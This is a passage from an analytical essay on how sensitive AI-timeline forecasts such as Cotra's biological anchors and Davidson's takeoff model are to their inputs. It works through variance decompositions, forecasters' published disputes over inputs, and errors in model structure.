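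If AI speeds up AI progress, the usual disagreements about inputs change the forecast less, because faster progress covers part of the gap between estimates. But forecasters can also disagree about how early AI starts to help, which matters about as much as a tenfold change in the compute requirement.

Davidson's published dates show the same narrowing. For requirements of about 10³³, 10³⁶ and 10³⁹ FLOP, he lists dates of 2043, 2050 and 2062 from Cotra's model and 2038, 2044 and 2050 from his own. Raising the requirement by six orders of magnitude therefore delays the date by 19 years in her model and 12 in his. Some of the narrowing occurs because he uses a wider effective FLOP gap for the higher requirements. A wider gap brings the date forward because AI systems that can do useful research arrive long before full automation.

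Davidson attributed about six years of the difference between the two models to help from earlier AI systems and about two years to faster growth in spending. In his model, spending accelerates once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, because he assumes investors notice its potential at that point. He also considered that running a weaker model for longer could substitute for a larger training run, which shortened his best-guess timeline by about another five years. Other additions pushed his dates later.

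Small differences can grow instead. If AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of computers, research input rises in proportion to software efficiency, S, and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − φ). When the returns to research are above 1, better software improves faster than worse software, so a small early lead widens. When they are below 1, progress slows and the lead shrinks.

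With GATE's default λ of 0.14 and returns of 1.25, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2% less time than the one before, so the eleventh takes 18% less time than the first. With returns of 0.8, the eleventh takes 27% more time than the first. Epoch AI cites evidence for software returns ranging from 0.5 to 3, which doesn't settle whether successive doublings get faster or slower.

Limits on algorithmic progress still matter in a model with feedback. GATE caps software improvement from 2025 onwards at 10,000-fold by default, and Epoch AI considers anything from 100-fold to a trillionfold plausible. Progress slows steadily as software approaches the cap. If research effort otherwise held the growth rate constant, software would follow the same gradual curve used earlier for Cotra's caps.

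The strength of the feedback is hard to measure, and changing it can move a forecast by years. The AI Futures Project reports that its 2025 model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. A significant part of the change came from expecting less help from AI before that point.

The timing of the feedback also affects how long superintelligence takes to follow. In one run on the project's website, making later doublings of the time horizon harder gave full automation of coding in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. Lengthening the current doubling time instead gave December 2039 and February 2044. The interval was four years and two months in both cases, likely because computing power grows more slowly by then, whichever input caused the delay.

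### Sampling all the inputs

The interaction between the rate of algorithmic progress and its cap is a good test of the two methods of sensitivity analysis. Take two rates, the 3-year halving time and sixfold a year, and two caps, 100-fold and none. The base-case dates for the four combinations are:

| | 100-fold cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-year halving time | 2055.1 | 2048.6 |
| Sixfold a year | 2055.1 | 2029.3 |

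In a one-at-a-time test that starts from the slow rate and the low cap, changing the rate does not affect the date, but changing the cap moves it by 6.5 years.

A global analysis uses all four combinations of the cap and the rate. If they are equally likely, the variance of the date is 112 (in years squared). Averaged over the rates, the date is 2055.1 with the cap and about 2039 without it. The variance of those two averages is 65, so the cap alone accounts for 58% of the total. The same calculation gives 21% for the rate, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 21%. Counting the interaction with each input, the total effect is 79% for the cap and 42% for the rate, which looked irrelevant in the first test.

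The ranges that the analyst chooses can reverse the ranking. When the effects are roughly proportional and the inputs are independent, each input contributes the square of its sensitivity multiplied by its standard deviation. In the base case without a cap, an order of magnitude in the requirement moves the date by 4.3 years. An extra 0.01 orders a year moves it by 1.2 years for algorithms and 1.0 for hardware. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 orders a year for the algorithmic rate and 0.03 for hardware, which corresponds to halving times of roughly 2 to 6 years and 2 to 3.3 years. The shares then depend on how uncertain the requirement is:

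| Input | Share if the requirement's standard deviation is 3 orders | Share if it is 1 order |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 78% | 28% |
| Algorithmic rate | 18% | 58% |
| Hardware rate | 4% | 14% |

Nothing about the model differs between the two columns. A forecaster who accepts Cotra's wide distribution will conclude that the requirement matters most, while one who is confident about the requirement will conclude that algorithms do. (The proportional approximation is rough for changes this large, but good enough to show the reversal.)

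Correlations between inputs make it even harder to divide the variance among them. If the algorithmic and hardware rates tend to be high together, perhaps because both depend on investment in AI, fast progress in one offsets slow progress in the other less often. A correlation of 0.5 between them adds about 9% to the variance in the left-hand column and 28% in the right-hand one. The two rates produce that extra variance jointly, so there is no single correct way to split it between them.

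### Published results

No global sensitivity analysis of Cotra's original model appears to have been published. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute treat her aggressive and conservative medians, 2040 and 2080, as roughly a 90% confidence interval for the median. But Cotra chose the inputs behind those medians by judgment, so the interval does not come from sampling.

Davidson's simulation is the nearest substitute. He ran his model 10,000 times with random inputs. For most inputs, he drew half the values from between a conservative value and his best guess, and half from between his best guess and an aggressive value, with each half spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. He drew the compute requirement from Cotra's distribution with his tenfold increase, and lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that even evolution's compute would be too little.

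He also correlated the inputs, so that fast growth of investment in one area of AI tended to come with fast growth in the others, and high requirements with wide effective FLOP gaps. When a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, he redrew every input except the requirement. This redrawing lowered the median effective FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

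Davidson then repeated the exercise with a much lower distribution for the requirement:

| Probability of full automation being possible | Median requirement about 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 |

Lowering the requirement by five orders of magnitude brings the median forward by almost ten years, or 1.9 years per order, compared with 2.7 to 4.3 years per order in the base case. The late tail moves much further than the median, as it does in Cotra's model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 for the main simulation, while Davidson's report gives 2043.

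Davidson did not allow any input to fall outside his conservative and aggressive values, which probably makes the range of dates too narrow. He also suspected that he had made the correlations too strong, which probably makes the range too wide by exaggerating the extremes.

These simulations were not used to divide the variance among the inputs. Davidson instead ranked them with a separate one-at-a-time test, moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Epoch AI describes this analysis as superficial. The ranking was:

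1. the compute requirement for full automation
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much doubling the research effort speeds up research
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold up research
7. how far longer thinking can replace training compute

However, the ranking is for takeoff speed, the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them, and it can't be assumed to hold for the arrival date. Narrowing the effective FLOP gap makes takeoff faster but full automation later, and an input that delays both milestones equally moves the arrival date without changing takeoff speed.

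The evidence from the newer tools is less formal. Based on experience with GATE, Epoch AI lists the model's most important inputs as the compute requirement, the range of compute over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research. GATE's documentation mentions a sensitivity analysis only as a future plan. The AI Futures Model has a basic sensitivity analysis, and its website has a separate slider for each of the five most influential inputs. Those inputs concern task length and AI's contribution to research, so we can learn little about Cotra's anchors from their ranking.

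## Whether the conclusions survive reasonable disagreement

The ranges in a sensitivity analysis are an analyst's guess at how far informed people disagree. Forecasters have also debated Cotra's model directly, and their debates show which input values they would change and whether they accept the model at all.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the model in his 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argues, among other things, that the inputs leave room to reach almost any date. He cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away, and points out that Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. When a character representing Open Philanthropy mentions the algorithmic halving time, Yudkowsky says he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined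 parameters" produced the thirty years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was right that the choice of inputs leaves a lot of freedom, since reruns of Cotra's model and its successor have given medians from 2028 to the late 2080s. But this doesn't show that Cotra chose her inputs to get thirty years. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky wrote that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less. Platt's law, the claim that forecasters tend to put advanced AI thirty years away, is also only a loose fit to past forecasts. In a comment on Karnofsky's reply, Matthew Barnett fitted a trend line to those forecasts that implied a wait of more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. Excluding forecasts of dates after 2100, the median wait was 25 years.

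Yudkowsky's main argument would still apply even if everyone agreed on the inputs. In his view, the date depends on how much computation is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computation a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. He thinks only the first can be usefully graphed. He argues that measurements of the brain don't supply the other two because engineers will use computation very differently. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive as soon as computers could draw that much power.

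Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved steadily with power use, its power use were just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and no better measure existed. He thinks computation meets these conditions. His reply answers the analogy fairly well, though it supports using the brain only as a rough guide to scale.

Holden Karnofsky argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021) that the model isn't meant to give a precise date. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by the brute-force training whose cost Cotra estimated. But if that method would work, he argued, developers will eventually use it or something cheaper, so the date when they can afford it is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive.

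Yudkowsky doubted Karnofsky's assumption that scaling would work. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. The scaling trends have mostly held since then, which favours Karnofsky. Yudkowsky has done better on the date. He expected AI well before 2050, through either deep learning or a new approach, and Astral Codex Ten judges that reasoning basically right.

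### Alexander's rerun

In 2022, Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* and tried his own values in Cotra's spreadsheet. He dropped the genome anchor and gave each of the other five a weight of 20%. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes "don't really do much".

The simplified six-anchor version gives 2061 with his inputs, compared with 2049 for Cotra's. Changing his inputs one at a time shows that some of them do quite a lot:

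| Alexander's change | Simplified median with only this change |
|---|---|
| New anchor weights | 2046 |
| Algorithmic halving time of 1.5 years | 2047 |
| Economic growth of 2% a year | 2050 |
| Hardware price halving time of 3.5 years | 2055 |
| Spending ceiling of 0.1% of output | 2055 |
| All five | 2061 |

The first two changes together give a forecast of 2044, and the last three together give 2067. The net shift is modest partly because Alexander was more optimistic than Cotra about some inputs and more pessimistic about others.

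Alexander noticed that four of the biological anchors report's six anchors gave dates within about twenty years of 2050, as did a forecasting website and a survey of AI researchers. He could not tell whether this agreement confirmed the date or reflected a shared habit. He imagined a Victorian scientist who expects ships to travel through space once they are as big as the Moon, and whose trend line gives exactly 2052. The example shows how a precise calculation can measure the wrong thing. Alexander thought the report deserved some weight, but it was so close to what he already believed that it hardly changed his mind.

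### Is 10³⁵ FLOP enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) reduces much of the disagreement to the question of how likely it is that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020 if computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016. In that world, a project like AlphaStar would have used 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, so the answer is the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough to build transformative AI with 2020 algorithms.

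Cotra's distribution implies about a 50% chance that the extra computation would be enough for transformative AI. Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%, and said he would have put it at 99% if he had not allowed for other people's views and for things he might have missed. He described five projects he thought would probably succeed, including a brain-sized model trained on thousands of video games and a simulated evolution designed to favour intelligence. Critics objected that although such projects sound enormous, nobody knows what abilities the extra computation would produce.

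Kokotajlo estimated that an 80% probability that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough for transformative AI would bring Cotra's median forward by roughly ten years, to about 2040. The simplified version of her model gives the same date if the probabilities within each side of that threshold keep their relative sizes. A probability of 90% gives 2039, and 25% gives 2062.

Raising the probability that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough from 80% to 90% changes little, because neither figure specifies how far below 10³⁵ FLOP the requirement might be. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in the 2020s has to believe that much less compute is enough, or that some other input is badly wrong.

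### The 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, 2023) is a written debate between Cotra, Kokotajlo (by then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Cotra's median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time was 13 years away, Kokotajlo's was 4 years and Erdil's was 40.

Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from the compute framework, but Kokotajlo's requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower because he gave less weight to the brain comparison and thought training could consist mostly of short tasks. He suggested 100 trillion predictions of the next moment plus 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a prediction covers one second, both parts contain 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so the long tasks only double the total. In the base case, that doubling delays the forecast arrival of transformative AI by about a year. An average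 horizon of 10⁴ to 10⁶ seconds, which is how Kokotajlo described Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, would delay it by 11 to 26 years compared with a one-second horizon.

By then Cotra also regarded short-horizon training with some tinkering as the default. She still expected a larger model and more tinkering than Kokotajlo did, because language models learned new skills poorly from a few examples and failed on unusual inputs.

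Cotra and Kokotajlo also disagreed about spending. Developers could still scale up quickly by buying more of the available chips, but within a few years further growth would require new factories and slow down. Cotra put the chance of reaching the milestone before that slowdown, within three or four years, at about 25%, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. To account for unexpected delays, Kokotajlo added about three years to his forecast. Erdil preferred to multiply the whole wait, which adds far more time to a long forecast.

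Erdil's median was longer mainly because he doubted the framework itself. A reader who later reviewed *AI Timelines* on LessWrong judged that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario, and that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive in his predictions for 2024.

### Two forecasters and two orders

When people disagree about several inputs, it is tempting to ask how many years each disagreement accounts for. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, accept the base case except for these values:

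| Input | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement in 2020 | 10³⁵ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Algorithmic halving time | 3 years | 1 year |
| Algorithmic progress cap | 1,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Spending ceiling | 0.1% of output | 1% of output |

In Ana's forecast, both algorithms and spending reach their limits before the crossing. At 2020 prices, 0.1% of output would have bought 10²⁷·³² FLOP, and hardware and economic growth together add 0.133 orders of magnitude a year. The crossing therefore comes (35 − 3 − 27.32)/0.133, or about 35, years after 2020, at 2055.1.

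Ben's forecast reaches neither limit. By 2025 his requirement has fallen to 10³²·⁵ FLOP, and a developer can afford 10²⁶·⁶ FLOP, which leaves a gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude. The three trends narrow it by 0.572 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap closes 10.3 years later, in 2035.3.

The next table replaces Ana's values with Ben's one at a time, keeping all earlier changes. It does this in two orders, first down the list from the requirement and then up the list from the spending ceiling.

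| Input changed | Years earlier, working down | Years earlier, working up | Average over all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Algorithmic halving time | 1.0 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| Algorithmic progress cap | 12.2 | 0 | 5.1 |
| Spending ceiling | 0.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Total (before rounding) | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

Changing the inputs one at a time from top to bottom makes the cap on algorithmic progress seem to explain most of the disagreement and spending almost none of it. In the reverse order, the cap explains none of it and spending explains a third. Both calculations are correct, but the order matters because a higher cap has no effect while algorithms improve slowly, and a higher spending ceiling has almost no effect if developers can afford the required compute before they reach the lower ceiling.

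The last column shows each input's Shapley value, calculated with a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. By convention, the rule gives equal weight to every order in which the inputs can be changed. Averaging over these orders hides how strongly the inputs interact.

Treating the algorithmic rate and cap as one input makes the result depend less on the order in which the inputs are changed. In any order, the two together account for 9 to 15 years of the gap between Ana's and Ben's dates, while neither the requirement nor the spending ceiling accounts for more than 6.5 years. This result depends on Ana and Ben differing only tenfold on the requirement. If Ben's requirement were 10³⁰ FLOP, adopting it alone would bring Ana's date forward by 22 years.

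### Three claims of different strength

The exact median is the model's weakest conclusion. Ana's and Ben's medians are twenty years apart, although their inputs differ only moderately compared with those in the published disputes. Alexander's inputs led to a median of about 2065, and Kokotajlo's question alone led to one of 2040.

A broader claim is that transformative AI has a substantial probability of arriving within a few decades. Karnofsky put the probability at 50% by 2060, and had trouble understanding anyone who put it below 25% or above 75%. The table below compares his ranges with the simplified version of the model. The row for higher requirements uses weights that Cotra could understand someone choosing. These place a total of one third on the long-horizon anchor and the anchors that require less compute, and 25% on none of the six anchors.

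| Inputs | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's defaults | 19% | 64% | 80% |
| Spending ceiling of 0.1% | 19% | 56% | 75% |
| Hardware price halving time of 5 years | 15% | 46% | 70% |
| More weight on high requirements | 8% | 35% | 54% |
| All three pessimistic changes | 6% | 17% | 34% |
| Algorithmic halving time of 8 months, no cap | 46% | 90% | 90% |
| Karnofsky's range | 10–50% | 25–75% | 33–90% |

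The broader claim holds under each pessimistic change on its own. The probability by 2060 falls below Karnofsky's range only when all three are combined, and the resulting 17% is still large for an event of this size. The rerun with superforecasters' inputs gave 35% by 2070, which is also consistent with the claim.

The near-term forecasts are much less stable. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 varies almost eightfold, and Astral Codex Ten points out that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of it arriving as early as the median date people favoured in 2026. A forecaster could therefore have relied on the model to judge how important the next few decades would be and still been badly misled about the next ten years.

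The ranking of individual inputs is about as fragile as the median. The cap drops from first place to last when Ana and Ben's values are changed in the reverse order. Published rankings from other models measure different outcomes or use different inputs. Rankings of broad groups, such as algorithms as a whole, are more stable as long as the amount of disagreement about each group stays the same.

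### Inputs that move together

Pessimistic values for different inputs may also be correlated. Carl Shulman argued, in a comment that Alexander found persuasive, that much software progress depends on hardware, because cheaper computation lets researchers run more experiments and makes new methods worth developing. If so, a slowdown in hardware progress could also slow algorithmic progress.

If hardware prices take 5 years to halve instead of 2.5, transformative AI arrives 8 years later in the base case. If algorithmic progress also slows to half its default speed from 2025, the delay grows to 21 years, so a test that varies only hardware prices could miss most of the delay.

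In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra described two of her revisions, the shorter training horizon and the focus on automating AI research, as "heavily entangled". A forecaster who accepts the focus on automating AI research has reason to accept the shorter horizon too, so treating the two changes as independent would overstate the likelihood of some combinations.

### Errors in the model's form

Even a perfect analysis of correlated inputs leaves out anything that has no input. Let C be the date when brute-force training becomes affordable, D the date when developers have suitable data and training environments, and N the date when somebody finds a different route. Ignoring other delays, transformative AI arrives at

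min(max(C, D), N)

Cotra's model calculates only the year when enough compute to train a transformative model becomes affordable. If developers don't have the right training environments until 2065 and there is no other route, transformative AI arrives on the same date whenever the compute becomes affordable between 2040 and 2060. A sensitivity analysis would still divide the variation in the model's output among the compute requirement, algorithms, hardware and spending, although none of them would affect the arrival date.

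Karnofsky accepted that the model leaves out factors that are "almost certain to be significant". A commenter on his reply thought data and environments were the weakest part of the case. The commenter argued that computation had been useful for GPT-3 because the internet already contained a huge amount of text to predict, and that other necessary skills might have no such supply. Kokotajlo answered that companies could pay people to build environments for a fraction of what they would spend on computation, but the commenter doubted that anyone knew what to build.

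A 2025 dispute over another forecast shows how much a model's form can matter. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, came with a model that extrapolated the length of tasks AI can complete. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected to the model's structure as well as its parameter values, including the assumption that each doubling of task length could take less time than the last. According to *The practical value of flawed models* (2025), titotal also found that the curve shown to the public did not match the one in the simulations.

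The assumed shape of the curve for AI task length over time can determine which inputs matter. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete must double 20 more times, and the first doubling takes six months. If every doubling takes equally long, the wait is 10 years, and requiring 40 doublings raises it to 20. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 20 doublings take 4.4 years and 40 take 4.9. Any number of doublings then fits within five years, so the required task length hardly matters. Sampling thousands of starting values and requirements under the first curve would not reveal that the second is possible.

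*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) disputes most of the criticism but accepts a few mistakes. It reports that addressing the errors and weaknesses moved one median for superhuman coding from August 2027 to November 2029, which doubles the wait counted from the critique in June 2025. It also argues that intuition combined with a flawed model is better than intuition alone. This is reasonable if the model exposes assumptions that others can check, as this one did.

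A model adds little independent evidence when its output matches what its builders already believed. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, said that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to lead author Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

Comparing a model with history can reveal some errors in its structure. Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's halving time implies that older methods could match newer ones with modestly more computation. For example, a language model built with pre-transformer methods should match GPT-2 with only about twice the computation. He doubted this, and later experiments on transformers support his doubt, because the newer design's advantage grew with scale.

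A single rate of algorithmic progress can't describe the improvement in chess programs either. Paul Christiano reported that modern software could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved about every 3.5 years. But the 1995 software could not reach 2015 performance with any realistic amount of computation.

Historical tests can't settle whether a model will hold for a system that nobody has built, so some forecasters assign a probability to the model's form being right. Erdil gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model like Davidson's captures all or most of what matters, and said that if it does, he would roughly agree with Cotra's dates. His own median for transformative AI was 40 years. Suppose the framework gives an 80% chance within that time. His median then implies a 20% chance over the same period if the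 framework fails.

Erdil expected a long wait in that case because he saw no other clear path to the milestone. Yudkowsky also rejected the framework, but he expected researchers to find methods that need less compute, which would make the milestone arrive sooner.
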